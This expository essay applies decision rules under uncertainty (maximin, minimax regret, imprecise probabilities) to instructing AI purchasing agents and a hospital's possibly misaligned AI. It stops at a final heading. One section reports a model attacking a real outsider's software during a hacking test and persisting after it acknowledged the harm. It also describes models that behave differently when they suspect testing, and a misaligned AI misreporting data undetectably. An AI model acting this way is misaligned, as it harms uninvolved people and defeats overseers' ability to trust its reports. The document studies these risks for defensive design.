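# Instructing AI delegates whose behavior cannot be forecast

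## Why a principal may have no forecast of a delegate's behavior

People delegate decisions and actions to lawyers, brokers and managers, and firms now delegate purchases and negotiations to AI agents, programs that work through a task in many steps without a person approving each one. Suppose a packaging firm will have an AI agent buy paper pulp from a mill overnight. Whoever writes the agent's instructions before the negotiation begins knows what the pulp is worth to the firm and how much money is available, but nobody at the firm knows whether the agent will start with a low offer, bluff, split the difference or walk away.

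The firm is the principal, the party for whom someone else acts. The agent is its delegate, as a human buyer doing the same job would be. An instruction is whatever the principal fixes beforehand, from a goal to a spending limit. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the principal. If the pulp is worth 100 to the firm (in thousands of pounds) and costs 80, the payoff is 20; with no deal it is 0. A guarantee is a minimum payoff that holds in every case the principal considers possible. Forbidding the agent to pay more than 100 guarantees the firm at least 0 if the agent obeys and the pulp is sound. A principal who thinks the agent might disobey does not have that guarantee.

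A principal can make some choices without forecasting the delegate's behavior. Suppose two resellers rent out the identical agent and one charges £50 a night more. The cheaper reseller is the better choice whatever the agent does. In game theory, an action a strictly dominates another action a′ if it gives a higher payoff whatever the other parties do, that is, if u(a, b) > u(a′, b) for every b, where u is the payoff and b is the actions of all the other parties.

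Dominance also lets a player predict a little about its opponent, because a competent opponent will not play a strictly dominated action, and eliminating one such action can reveal another. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives a game in which Player 1 has a trusting action that yields 5 if Player 2 refrains from exploiting it and −2 otherwise. Refraining is strictly dominated for Player 2. Once it is eliminated, the trusting action is dominated as well, and Player 1 drops it. Each further round of this reasoning requires more assumptions. In this game, Player 1 has to be competent and also has to count on Player 2's competence.

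For most pairs of instructions, neither is better in every case. Capping the agent at 70 is worse than capping it at 100 if the mill will not sell below 90, because the firm gets no pulp under the lower cap. The lower cap is better if the mill's agent reduces its price only for a buyer who plainly cannot pay more. To choose between the caps, the firm needs some view of how the two agents will bargain.

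### Risk and uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) proposed reserving "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. A fire insurer with records from ten thousand warehouses faces risk, because it can estimate next year's losses fairly closely. So does someone drawing from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls. If the mix of the 100 balls is unknown, that person has no single probability distribution to work with. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, or ambiguity. The firm faces it tonight if nobody has records of a run of comparable nights.

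Some people reject the distinction because anyone can put a number on any event, if only by asking at what odds they would bet on it. Some economists even hold that Knight agreed, and that he meant to distinguish hazards people can insure against from hazards where the insurance market breaks down because coverage makes people careless or attracts only the bad risks. The firm could write down "70 percent chance of a deal below 80", but the number would be of little use. A colleague with the same facts could write 30 percent, neither could show the other to be wrong, and the better instruction might change with the number.

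In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer write Γ for a game, meaning the actions open to each party and the payoffs from every combination of them, and Π(Γ) for the outcome when the delegates play it. The usual way to judge an instruction is by its expected payoff, E[u(Π(Γ))], which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. The firm knows u, because it knows what each price would be worth to it, but it can't calculate the expected payoff without the probabilities of the different outcomes Π(Γ), which it lacks.

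### Where the probabilities go missing

A principal may have no forecast partly because of why it delegates. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's setting, principals hand over a game because their delegates are better placed to judge it. To compute the expected payoff, the principals would have to evaluate the game properly themselves, which they could not or would not do. If a firm could forecast every offer its agent would make, it would hardly need the agent, except to save time.

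Human organizations have always had this problem, and they partly make up for the missing forecast by knowing the people they choose. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* describes directors who choose executives, who in turn choose the subordinates who make most of the decisions. On this account, control "consists mainly of selecting some one else to do the 'controlling.'" A director may have no idea what a purchasing manager will do on a given night but still know the manager well from references and years of results. A principal has much less evidence of this kind about an AI agent released last month.

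Even a principal who understands the game perfectly may also be unable to predict how the delegates will play it. Suppose the pulp is worth 100 to the firm, the mill would sell at anything above 60, and both agents know both figures. Each agent names one final price, and they have a deal only if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. If the mill's agent will insist on 90, the firm's agent does best to name 90, because a payoff of 10 beats a payoff of 0. If the firm's agent will insist on 65, the mill's agent does best to name 65. A pair of actions that are best replies to each other is a Nash equilibrium, and this game has one at every price between 60 and 100. If the firm's agent names 65 and the mill's agent names 90, each plays its part in a different equilibrium, so there is no deal and both sides lose. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that game theory has no widely accepted,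 universal procedure for choosing an action in such cases. An analyst can list the equilibria without being able to say which one, if any, the delegates will reach.

The firm might try to avoid this problem by agreeing terms directly with the mill, without the agents, but the principals' own beliefs can prevent a deal. If the firm expects its agent to get the pulp for 65 and the mill expects to be paid 95, each expects a gain of 35 from a deal that creates only 40. A proposal to settle at 80 gives each side 20, so both turn it down. Sauerberg and Oesterheld make the point with Chicken, a game where two drivers head for each other and each wants the other to swerve. If both drivers expect the other to give way, neither will accept a coin toss to decide who swerves. The drivers also have a reason to overstate their confidence. A driver who claims to be certain of winning is in effect announcing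 that they will not swerve, which gives the other driver a reason to do so. When one side asks what the other expects, the answer is therefore a bargaining position and may not be what the other side believes.

Some obstacles to forecasting are specific to AI delegates. A vendor can replace the model behind an agent from one night to the next, and the firm's experience was with the old model. Behavior also depends on wording in ways that few principals would think to check. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported in April 2026 that the phrasing of a user's message affects a model's sycophancy, or how readily it tells users what they want to hear. Two people at the firm could write what they both think is the same instruction and get different behavior.

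### Predicting the result without the moves

A principal who cannot predict a delegate's actions can sometimes still predict the result, an idea found in writing about artificial agents smarter than their designers. A weak chess player facing a championship-strength program cannot predict its next move, since anyone who could do that reliably would play as well as the program does. But the player can predict with great confidence that the program will win, based on what it is built to achieve and how good it is at achieving it. In the same way, the firm could trust a capable agent to find the lowest listed price for a standard part without knowing which sites it would search or in what order.

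The inference holds only when one side is more skilled than the other. If the chess program plays a copy of itself, the weak player no longer knows who will win. The mill also has an agent, quite possibly running on the same model, so the principal may not be able to predict which agent will do better.

The inference also depends on skill determining the outcome, and in the pulp negotiation skill alone does not determine the price. Oesterheld and Conitzer observe of their own example that even brilliant strategists may fail to settle on the same equilibrium. Better delegates on both sides would therefore not necessarily make a breakdown less likely.

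A principal may also not know what the agent is pursuing. A chess program's goal is clear from the rules, but an agent whose training rewarded closing deals can be expected to close them, perhaps at a price that is bad for the principal. Oesterheld and Conitzer set this problem aside by assuming that delegates have no interests that conflict with the principal's, and they point out that most economic writing on principals and agents assumes the opposite.

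A principal can correctly forecast the result without knowing how the delegate will reach it. A chess program can only make legal moves on a board, but an agent with a browser, an email account and a company card has far more ways to reach its goal, and some of them could hurt uninvolved people.

### An unforeseen attack during a test

In July 2026, AISI was testing the hacking skills of several AI models when one of them, Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to attack a real software project whose maintainer had no part in the test. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to AISI (2026), which published its investigation of the causes that October. The model had described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. It was therefore natural to think that the model had mistaken real people for fictional ones, and that giving it the facts would solve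 the problem.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tried that remedy. They returned to the moment just before the attack and edited the running summary of past work that the model relies on in long tasks, adding pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. Then they let the model continue in a simulation without internet access. With about four additions, the model usually answered, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and fell outside its task. But it kept attacking, and did so in every run even with sixteen additions. A further section explicitly telling it not to attack greatly reduced the attacks, though the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

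This is awkward for a principal, because the easiest way to get a forecast is to ask the agent what it would do. Järviniemi and colleagues found the same gap between answers and behavior in most of the other models they tried, which came from more than one company. The size of the gap depended on the question. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

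They also ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios and counted how often each one went as far as trying to deliver an attack on an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3 percent. Among the models from OpenAI, another developer, the rate rose with successive releases, from 0 percent for GPT-5.5 to 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra. A forecast based on the previous version would have been far too high for Mythos 5.1 and too low for the two later OpenAI models.

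Even GPT-5.5's zero is hard to interpret. In its recorded reasoning, the model mostly gave practical obstacles as its grounds for stopping, so it might behave differently where the obstacles are smaller. The newer Anthropic models had low figures, but they also suspected far more often that their conduct was being tested, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the drop to better alignment. GPT-6 Astra's figure is doubtful because in 89 percent of runs its reasoning included statements that its tool results were fabricated.

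This evidence all comes from cybersecurity exercises run with the models' usual safeguards against hacking switched off, and it doesn't measure how often purchasing agents behave this way. But it does make it harder to rely on an agent's description of itself, or on its predecessor's record, to forecast what the agent will do.

### What the principal can fix beforehand

The firm can still decide several things before the agent starts. It can give the agent a goal that differs somewhat from its own, for example by telling it to give more weight to avoiding missed deliveries than the firm itself does. It can narrow the agent's options by naming the suppliers it may approach and the terms it may offer. For situations where the agent cannot tell what will happen, the firm can prescribe a decision rule, such as judging each offer by its worst possible result. If the agent's vendor agrees, the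 firm can pay it a share of the savings instead of a flat fee. The firm can also set limits, such as a price ceiling, either in the agent's instructions or by having its bank enforce them on the card.

The firm can do some of these alone tonight, but others require the mill's participation. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example, a principal changes its delegate's goal only if the other principal makes the matching change, and each delegate can see the other's instructions.

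## A buyer choosing among four instructions without exact probabilities

The packaging firm also needs a wrapping machine, worth 100 to it (again in thousands of pounds). If the night ends without a deal, the payoff is 0. The firm can act alone here, since the seller has no say in what the firm tells its own delegate. It is considering four instructions:

- Free hand: the delegate may agree to any price.
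- Cap: the delegate may agree to any price up to 80.
- Quick purchase: the delegate must take the first price at or below 90.
- List price: the firm does without a delegate and pays 95.

The delegate may be skilled, eager to close or stubborn, and nobody at the firm knows which. A skilled delegate with a free hand pays 60, for a payoff of 40. An eager one pays 115, which is 15 more than the machine is worth, and a stubborn one buys nothing. Suppose the cap makes even a skilled delegate slightly less effective, so it pays 70.

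| Instruction | Skilled | Eager | Stubborn | Worst payoff | Largest regret | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free hand | 40 | −15 | 0 | −15 | 35 | 8.3 |
| Cap | 30 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 16.7 |
| Quick purchase | 15 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 25 | 11.7 |
| List price | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 35 | 5 |

These payoffs are based on two assumptions. The first is that the delegate obeys the instruction, which for price caps has to be checked by observation. The second is that the instruction does not change what kind of delegate the firm gets, an assumption Troffaes (2007) calls act-state independence in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*.

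The quick purchase is better than the list price with every kind of delegate, so the list price is dominated. Each of the other three instructions is best with one kind of delegate, so the buyer can't use dominance to choose among them.

### Rules that need no probabilities

A very cautious firm looks at the worst result of each instruction and chooses the instruction whose worst result is best. This is maximin. Write d for an instruction, θ for the kind of delegate and u(d, θ) for the payoff. The firm then chooses the d that maximizes min_θ u(d, θ), which is the quick purchase. It gets at least 10 whatever the delegate is like, but if the delegate turns out to be skilled it gets 15 when it could have had 40. (Here the firm applies maximin to its own choice. Ordering the delegate to apply it during the negotiation is a different instruction.)

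Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed, is based on that shortfall. The regret of instruction d with a delegate of kind θ is the best payoff any instruction gives with that delegate minus the payoff d gives: r(d, θ) = max_e u(e, θ) − u(d, θ), where e ranges over all the instructions. The firm chooses the instruction whose largest regret is smallest. The best payoffs in the three columns are 40, 20 and 10, so the cap has regrets of 10, 0 and 10. Its largest regret is well below that of any other instruction.

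Minimax regret is awkward because adding an option nobody wants can change which instruction it selects. Suppose someone at the firm suggests holding out until the last day, which would yield 35 with a stubborn delegate and −20 with the others. Its largest regret is 60, so the firm would never choose it. But it raises the best payoff with a stubborn delegate to 35, which raises the cap's largest regret from 10 to 35. The rule then selects the quick purchase, whose largest regret is 25. The firm can reply that only instructions it would seriously consider belong on the list, but then it has to decide which those are before applying the rule.

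The Hurwicz rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, scores each instruction by α × (best payoff) + (1 − α) × (worst payoff), where α is a weight between 0 and 1 that expresses optimism. The firm has to choose α itself, because the rule gives no method for setting it. At α = 0 the rule is the same as maximin. The free hand scores 55α − 15, the cap 30α and the quick purchase 10 + 5α. The firm therefore chooses the quick purchase if α is below 0.4, the cap if α is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the free hand if α is above 0.6.

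### A set of probabilities

The firm may know a little about the delegate, but not enough to assign exact probabilities. For example, it might judge that the probability is at least 0.3 for a skilled delegate, at least 0.1 for an eager one, and at least 0.1 for a stubborn one. These minimums leave half the probability unassigned. The firm's set P contains every distribution that meets all three.

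The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a set to a committee whose members each have exact probabilities but disagree. The expected payoff of an instruction d under one member's distribution p is E_p[u(d)] = Σ p(θ)u(d, θ). Because this is linear in p, its lowest and highest values over the set always occur at a corner, where one kind of delegate gets all the unassigned probability, so three calculations per instruction are enough to find both values.

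| Probabilities (skilled, eager, stubborn) | Free hand | Cap | Quick purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 30.5 | 26 | 14 |
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 3 | 21 | 11.5 |
| 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 10.5 | 11 | 11.5 |

In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper later published in a journal in 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) studied the rule of maximizing the lowest expected payoff, min_{p∈P} E_p[u(d)]. The lowest expected payoffs here are 3, 11 and 11.5, so the firm makes the quick purchase, which has the highest value by half a point.

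Gilboa and Schmeidler motivate the rule with bets on the color of a ball drawn from one of two urns. The first urn is half red and half black, and the mix in the second is unknown. Many people don't care which color they bet on in either urn but would rather bet on the first urn. No single probability for the second urn explains this, since red and black can't both be less likely than one half. The rule explains it by valuing each bet at its lowest expected utility over a set of probabilities.

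Gilboa and Schmeidler also prove which preferences lead to the rule. Besides standard conditions such as transitivity, they assume certainty-independence and uncertainty aversion. Certainty-independence means that mixing two options with the same sure payoff does not change which one is preferred. Uncertainty aversion means that someone who is indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one. For example, tossing a fair coin to decide which color to bet on gives a 50 percent chance of winning from the second urn, whatever it contains. People whose preferences meet all the conditions choose as if they were maximizing the lowest expected payoff over some set of probabilities. The theorem derives that set from their preferences, so the firm can't use it to decide which floors to write down.

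Two other rules only eliminate options. Under E-admissibility, which the philosopher Isaac Levi championed, d remains if at least one p in P gives it the highest expected payoff. Under maximality, which comes from the statistician Peter Walley, d remains unless some single alternative e has a higher expected payoff under every p in P (E_p[u(e)] > E_p[u(d)]). Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues point out in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that both rules, like maximin over P, reduce to maximizing ordinary expected payoff if P has only one member.

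For the firm, neither rules out the free hand, the cap or the quick purchase, because each has the highest value in one row of the table. This doesn't mean they are equally good. If they were, a small improvement to one would make it the best, but the firm could add 0.5 to every payoff of the free hand without ruling out the other two.

Troffaes gives a case where the two rules differ. A coin lands heads with a probability somewhere between 0.28 and 0.70. The first bet pays 0 on heads and 4 on tails, the second pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and a safe bet pays 2.35 either way. At every probability in the range, at least one of the first two bets has a higher expected payoff than the safe bet, so the safe bet is not E-admissible. But neither has a higher expected payoff across the whole range, so the safe bet is maximal. Someone using maximin over the set would also choose it. Taking the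 first bet with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.8 yields 2.4 on average whichever way the coin falls, so the safe bet looks like a poor choice for anyone free to randomize.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice of one option over another objectively rational if every distribution in the set supports it, and subjectively rational if the chosen option has the higher minimum. For the firm, choosing either the cap or the quick purchase over paying list price is objectively rational, but choosing the quick purchase over the cap is not.

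The Hurwicz rule also works with the set, giving weight α to the highest expected payoff and 1 − α to the lowest. The free hand scores 3 + 27.5α, the cap 11 + 15α and the quick purchase 11.5 + 2.5α. The quick purchase scores highest when α is below 0.04, the cap when α is between 0.04 and 0.64, and the free hand when α is above 0.64. Only a very pessimistic firm would therefore choose the quick purchase. A firm that minimized its largest shortfall in expected payoff would also choose the cap, since that shortfall is 4.5 for the cap, 16.5 for the quick purchase and 18 for the free hand.

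### Why not settle on one distribution?

The usual objection to Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty, that anyone can put a number on any event, also applies to using sets of probabilities. The firm has to choose an instruction anyway, and with a single distribution it would not have to argue about which decision rule to use. If it assigns equal probabilities, the cap is the best choice by a comfortable margin.

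Equal probabilities are less neutral than they look, because they depend on how the delegates are grouped. Suppose a colleague divides stubborn delegates into those that walk out at once, those that repeat one offer all night and those that let the deadline pass. With five equally likely kinds, the cap has an expected payoff of 10 and the quick purchase 11, so the new grouping changes the recommendation.

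The firm could think harder about the probabilities, but the philosopher Weirich argues in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities* that reflection can't make up for missing information. Someone who insists on a single number would assign heads a probability of 0.5 both for a coin that has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses and for a coin nobody has tossed, though there is far more evidence about the first coin. Defenders of single probabilities reply that the difference shows up later, because another toss will hardly change the first number but will change the second a lot. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this difference is real but doesn't explain why someone would prefer to bet on the tested coin now.

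Even Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *Rejoinder*, who defend the standard approach, grant that it does not answer what makes beliefs reasonable.

 

A compromise is to state one distribution and record how easily the decision would change. A commenter in the online discussion *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities* would try something like this before resorting to a set. The firm's record would show that, when the set P is drawn as a triangle, the cap is best in about 82 percent of its area, the free hand in 18 percent, and the quick purchase in 0.2 percent. The firm would avoid the quick purchase under almost any distribution it chose from the set, though these areas are not probabilities.

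### Caution and likely gains

That sliver is also the best evidence for the common complaint that maximin ignores likely gains. In its plain form, the rule does ignore them. If the skilled delegate's payoff with a free hand rose from 40 to 90, the firm would still make the quick purchase, because the worst payoffs would be the same.

The set is a partial remedy because its floor of 0.3 ensures that a large enough gain counts. With the payoff at 90, the free hand's lowest expected payoff is 0.3 × 90 − 0.6 × 15 = 18, and the firm switches to it. With the original numbers, though, the firm gives up 12 points at one corner and 9.5 at another to gain half a point at the third. That is hard to justify unless going without the machine would harm the firm in a way that the payoff of 0 leaves out, such as by halting a production line.

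Extreme caution makes more sense against an opponent. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, suggest that people avoid the unknown urn because in ordinary life someone who offers a bet may have rigged it. They consider aversion to unknown odds rational where another party can manipulate the odds, and a mistake where nobody can. The firm faces both situations, because the seller does not choose whether the delegate is skilled but does choose its own prices. The seller may raise them if it learns that the delegate must accept any price up to 90.

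### Where the set ends

The firm's floors are rough judgments, and small changes to them can change its choice. If the floor for a skilled delegate is s, the lowest expected payoff is 30s + 2 for the cap and 5s + 10 for the quick purchase. These are equal at s = 0.32, so a firm that sets the floor at 0.33 instead of 0.30 chooses the cap under maximin. The quick purchase then also fails E-admissibility and maximality, because the cap has a higher expected payoff under every remaining distribution.

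A slightly wrong floor does little damage here, because the two instructions are almost equally good at the point where the choice flips. Ball and Kattwinkel (2024), in *Robust Robustness*, show that the damage can be much greater in other cases. In their example, a seller knows only that the median buyer values a good at some amount λ. Posting a price of exactly λ guarantees an expected revenue of λ/2, and no other method guarantees as much. But if the median is even slightly below λ, then under some distributions of buyers' values nobody buys at that price and revenue is zero.

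Ball and Kattwinkel note that this kind of collapse can't happen in a model with a few separate cases if only the probabilities can be slightly wrong. It can happen if the cases themselves can be slightly wrong, and the firm's table has this weakness. An eager delegate under the cap pays exactly 80. If the seller won't go below 80.5, there is no deal, and the cap's lowest expected payoff falls from 11 to 9. The quick purchase is more vulnerable because eager and stubborn delegates both pay exactly 90. If the lowest price they can get is 90.5, the quick purchase's lowest expected payoff falls from 11.5 to 4.5. Ball and Kattwinkel recommend enlarging the set to include every distribution within some distance of it, then choosing again. For the firm, this would mean allowing for prices slightly worse than those in the table before fixing the limits at 80 and 90.

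### What a pilot run does to the set

The firm could try the delegate on a small pilot purchase first. The standard way to learn from the result is to update every distribution in the set separately by Bayes' rule and keep all the updated distributions. Suppose a skilled delegate gets a good discount in the pilot with probability 0.8 and the other kinds with probability 0.2. If the pilot yields a good discount, a distribution that assigned probability p to skill now assigns it 0.8p / (0.8p + 0.2(1 − p)). The range for skill moves from 0.3–0.8 to about 0.63–0.94.

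The lowest expected payoffs are now 20.5 for the free hand, 20 for the cap and 13.2 for the quick purchase, so a maximin firm gives the delegate a free hand. After a poor discount, the firm chooses the quick purchase, whose lowest expected payoff is 10.5. Before the pilot, this plan guarantees an expected payoff of at least 14.3, compared with 11.5 without a pilot, so the firm should be willing to pay up to 2.8 for the pilot.

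These results depend on the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Järviniemi and colleagues found that newer models often suspect they are being tested, so an eager delegate might bargain carefully in a pilot and then overpay on the night. If eager delegates also get a good discount in the pilot with probability 0.8, the lowest expected payoff after a good pilot is 3.2 with the free hand and 20 with the cap. A firm that can't rule this out should keep the cap even after a good pilot.

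A firm that starts with no floors cannot narrow its range. If the probability of skill can be anything from 0 to 1, it can still be anything from 0 to 1 after a good discount, because a probability that starts at 0 stays there. Philosophers call this belief inertia. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Walley answers that complete ignorance is of little practical use as a starting point, but that sets of probabilities close to it can give reasonable results. Even a floor of 0.01 for skill would rise to 0.91 after five independent good pilots.

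Some pilots widen the range. Suppose the vendor's records show that exactly half its delegates are skilled and half are stubborn. The free hand then has an expected payoff of 20, the cap 15 and the quick purchase 12.5. The firm runs a pilot, but the log records only whether the talks were short or long. With a soft seller, a skilled delegate finishes quickly and a stubborn one haggles for hours. With a tough seller, a skilled delegate needs hours and a stubborn one soon walks out. The firm has no idea whether the seller was soft or tough.

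Short talks therefore indicate skill if the seller was soft and stubbornness if it was tough, and long talks indicate the reverse. Whether the talks are short or long, the probability of skill widens from exactly 0.5 to the whole range from 0 to 1, an effect called dilation. The lowest expected payoff of the free hand drops to 0, and the maximin firm switches to the quick purchase whatever is in the log. If the firm foresees this, it will pay up to 7.5 to avoid the pilot.

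### Keeping to a plan

Al-Najjar and Weinstein see paying to avoid free information as a sign that the whole approach is flawed. They compare it to a statistician choosing not to look at the available data. They also argue that the obvious repairs fail. For example, a firm that doesn't foresee its own change of mind can end up with an option that is worse in every case than another it could have had.

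A firm that forces itself to keep to its original plan can instead end up basing later choices on sunk costs. Al-Najjar and Weinstein describe an urn with 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in unknown proportion. For a fee, a player can buy a bet that pays 10 if the ball drawn is yellow. If it is not yellow, the player then bets on black or red, whether or not they bought the first bet. A player who dislikes unknown odds and keeps to the plan bets on red after paying a fee of 3, because red and yellow together have a known probability of two thirds. If the fee is above 10/3, the same player declines the first bet and later bets on black. The player has the same information and the same remaining bets in both cases, so the choice between red and black depends on a sunk cost.

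Another repair is to discard whichever distributions would upset the plan. For the short and long talks, the firm would have to drop all distributions that put skill below about 0.29 after reading the log, even though the log contains no evidence against them.

The economist Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of three ain't bad* that these drawbacks come from a trade-off. A theory can allow every attitude to unknown odds, make each choice depend only on what may still happen, or ensure that people carry out their original plans, but it can't fully do all three. On Siniscalchi's account, someone who refuses information still values it, but values the ability to commit more. The firm fits this description, because reading the log would do it no harm if it could commit to the free hand beforehand.

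Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, raised a related problem with two bets offered one after the other. For the firm, these could be side contracts with an insurer. The first costs the firm 10 if the delegate is skilled and pays 15 if it isn't. The second pays 15 if the delegate is skilled and costs 10 if it isn't. Signing both yields a sure 5. If the probability that the delegate is skilled is only known to lie between 0.3 and 0.8, the expected payoff ranges from −5 to 7.5 for the first contract and from −2.5 to 10 for the second. A permissive rule such as Levi's therefore allows the firm to turn down both and end with nothing. Elga concludes that a perfectly rational agent has exact probabilities, though two such agents with the same evidence may have different ones.

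Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that this argument does not defeat maximin over the set, crediting Sahlin and Weirich among others. A firm that looks ahead knows that if it signs the first contract, it will also sign the second, because a sure 5 is better than a possible −5. If it refuses the first, it will refuse the second and get 0. So it signs both. Elga adds that the same rule can require someone to pay to avoid relevant information, as the firm would with its pilot log.

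Levi accepted that his rule permits refusing both bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even if an argument defeated every decision rule for sets of probabilities, it would not show that such sets misdescribe what people believe. That reply is little help to a firm that has to decide. But the firm has an advantage over Elga's bettor because it writes its instructions before the delegate starts. It can compare whole plans at the outset, including which contracts to sign and which instruction to give after each pilot result, and have someone approve the chosen plan before anyone reads the log.

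## A hospital delegating to an AI that may be aligned or misaligned

The packaging firm did not know how good its delegate was, but it assumed the delegate was trying to help. A hospital that lets an AI system choose patients for a risky treatment may doubt that the AI is trying to help. The AI may be aligned, meaning it chooses patients as the hospital would want, or misaligned, meaning it pursues some other goal.

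*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) analyzes this problem for a hospital that has limited information about its patients and knows nothing about the AI. Patients are grouped, for instance by age, and past records show the share p of each group that the treatment helps. Treating a patient scores +1 if the treatment helps and −1 if it doesn't, and leaving a patient untreated scores 0, so treatment is worthwhile when the chance that it helps is above one half. The AI sees additional data, such as scans or genetic markers, but the hospital doesn't know how well these predict whether the treatment will help.

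The hospital can set the share of each group that the AI must treat. It can check compliance by counting patients, without understanding the AI's individual choices. It can also restrict the AI's data so that no input moves a patient's estimated chance of success above a limit H or below a limit L.

Fixing the share of patients treated matters because an AI that controls that share can do more damage. In the first version of *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang 2025), the AI reports how the data predict success, and the hospital treats everyone whose reported chance is at least one half. Suppose the treatment helps 40 patients in 100, and a new marker picks out exactly those 40. A misaligned AI can report that the treatment helps none of them and two thirds of the other 60. The report matches the known total of 40, so the hospital can't detect the lie and treats the 60 people the treatment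 doesn't help. If the hospital had fixed the number at 40, the AI could have caused at most 40 of them to be treated.

### A group in which 60 percent benefit

If the treatment would help 60 of 100 patients, treating everyone gives 60 − 40 = 20, or 0.2 per patient, whether the AI is aligned or misaligned.

Now suppose the AI chooses 60 patients using unrestricted data. In the best case, the data identify everyone who would benefit and an aligned AI treats exactly those people, for a payoff of 0.6. In the worst case, the data are just as good, but a misaligned AI treats all 40 patients who would not benefit. It has to fill the other 20 places with patients who would, so the payoff is −0.2.

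Fudenberg and Liang combine the two cases with the Hurwicz rule, putting weight η on the worst case and 1 − η on the best. The AI's choice is then worth 0.6 − 0.8η, compared with 0.2 for treating everyone, so the hospital lets the AI choose if η is below one half and treats everyone if η is above it.

Suppose instead that no input can raise the estimated chance of success above 75 percent, and the AI must treat 80 patients. In the best case, it leaves out 20 people who would not benefit, so the payoff is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. A misaligned AI would do the most damage by leaving out 20 people who would benefit, but its data cannot identify them with certainty, so at most 75 percent of those it leaves out, or 15 people, would have benefited. The other 45 people who would benefit are among the 80 it treats, so the payoff is at worst 0.45 − 0.35 = 0.1. The hospital now delegates as long as η is below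 two thirds.

The general formulas give the same figures. The treatment rate that gives an aligned AI the most scope is r = (p − L)/(H − L), which is 0.6/0.75 = 0.8 here. At that rate, the best payoff is r(2H − 1) = 0.4. When r is above one half, the worst payoff is 2(p − H) + r(2H − 1), which is −0.3 + 0.4 = 0.1 here.

| What the hospital fixes | Best | Worst | Delegates if η is below |
|---|---|---|---|
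| Treat everyone, no AI | 0.2 | 0.2 | – |
| AI treats 60%, unrestricted data | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.50 |
| AI treats 80%, unrestricted data | 0.4 | 0 | 0.50 |
| AI treats 80%, upper limit of 75% | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.67 |
| AI treats 60%, lower limit of 20% | 0.44 | −0.2 | 0.38 |

With unrestricted data, changing the treatment rate from 60 to 80 percent lowers the best case by 0.2 and raises the worst by 0.2. Fudenberg and Liang prove that this one-for-one exchange holds in every group, so limits on treatment rates can raise the worst case only by lowering the best case by the same amount. The upper limit on the data, however, raises the worst case by 0.1 at the same 80 percent rate without lowering the best case.

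Fudenberg and Liang define the risk-reward frontier as the set of designs that no other design beats when they are compared on their best and worst payoffs. With one group and fixed limits on the data, the frontier is a straight line from ignoring the AI to relying on it fully, so a hospital with a given η chooses one of those two extremes. With several groups, the frontier has a kink at each point where the hospital hands another group over to the AI.

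The 75 percent limit is only one choice. For a group with p above one half, the best upper limit is √(p/2η) over a middle range of η. In the example, a hospital with η below 0.3 should set no limit, 75 percent is best when η is about 0.53, and some delegation is worthwhile until η reaches 5/6. But the gains become tiny well before that. At η = 2/3, the best design is worth 0.211, compared with 0.2 for treating everyone, and the difference would hardly cover the cost of installing the AI.

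### Which information to withhold

In the last row of the table, the hospital restricts the wrong kind of information. A lower limit of 20 percent means the AI can never be sure that a patient won't benefit. An aligned AI then fails to treat some patients it should have treated, while a misaligned one does as much harm as before.

Without an AI, the hospital would treat everyone in this group, so the AI is useful only for finding patients who shouldn't be treated. Evidence that treatment will fail helps it find them, but evidence that treatment will certainly succeed mostly helps a misaligned AI, which can deny those patients treatment. In a group with p below one half, the hospital would treat nobody by default, so the AI should instead have evidence that can prove a patient will benefit, but only weak evidence that a patient won't.

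Fudenberg and Liang assume that the hospital can find or construct data with any limits it likes, and they leave open how to derive the limits from real data. Adding noise, the obvious way to impose such a one-sided limit, doesn't work well. Suppose the hospital replaces each patient's record, with probability 5/8, with that of a random patient in the same group. This keeps every estimate at or below 75 percent, but also at or above 37.5 percent. The best and worst payoffs become 0.3 and 0, and the hospital should delegate only if η is below one third, so it does worse than it would with no noise.

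A test for a dangerous allergy to the drug comes closer to what the hospital needs, because a positive result rules the treatment out and a negative one leaves its success uncertain. But the hospital has to know this beforehand and make sure the AI can't infer more from other records.

### Where delegation starts

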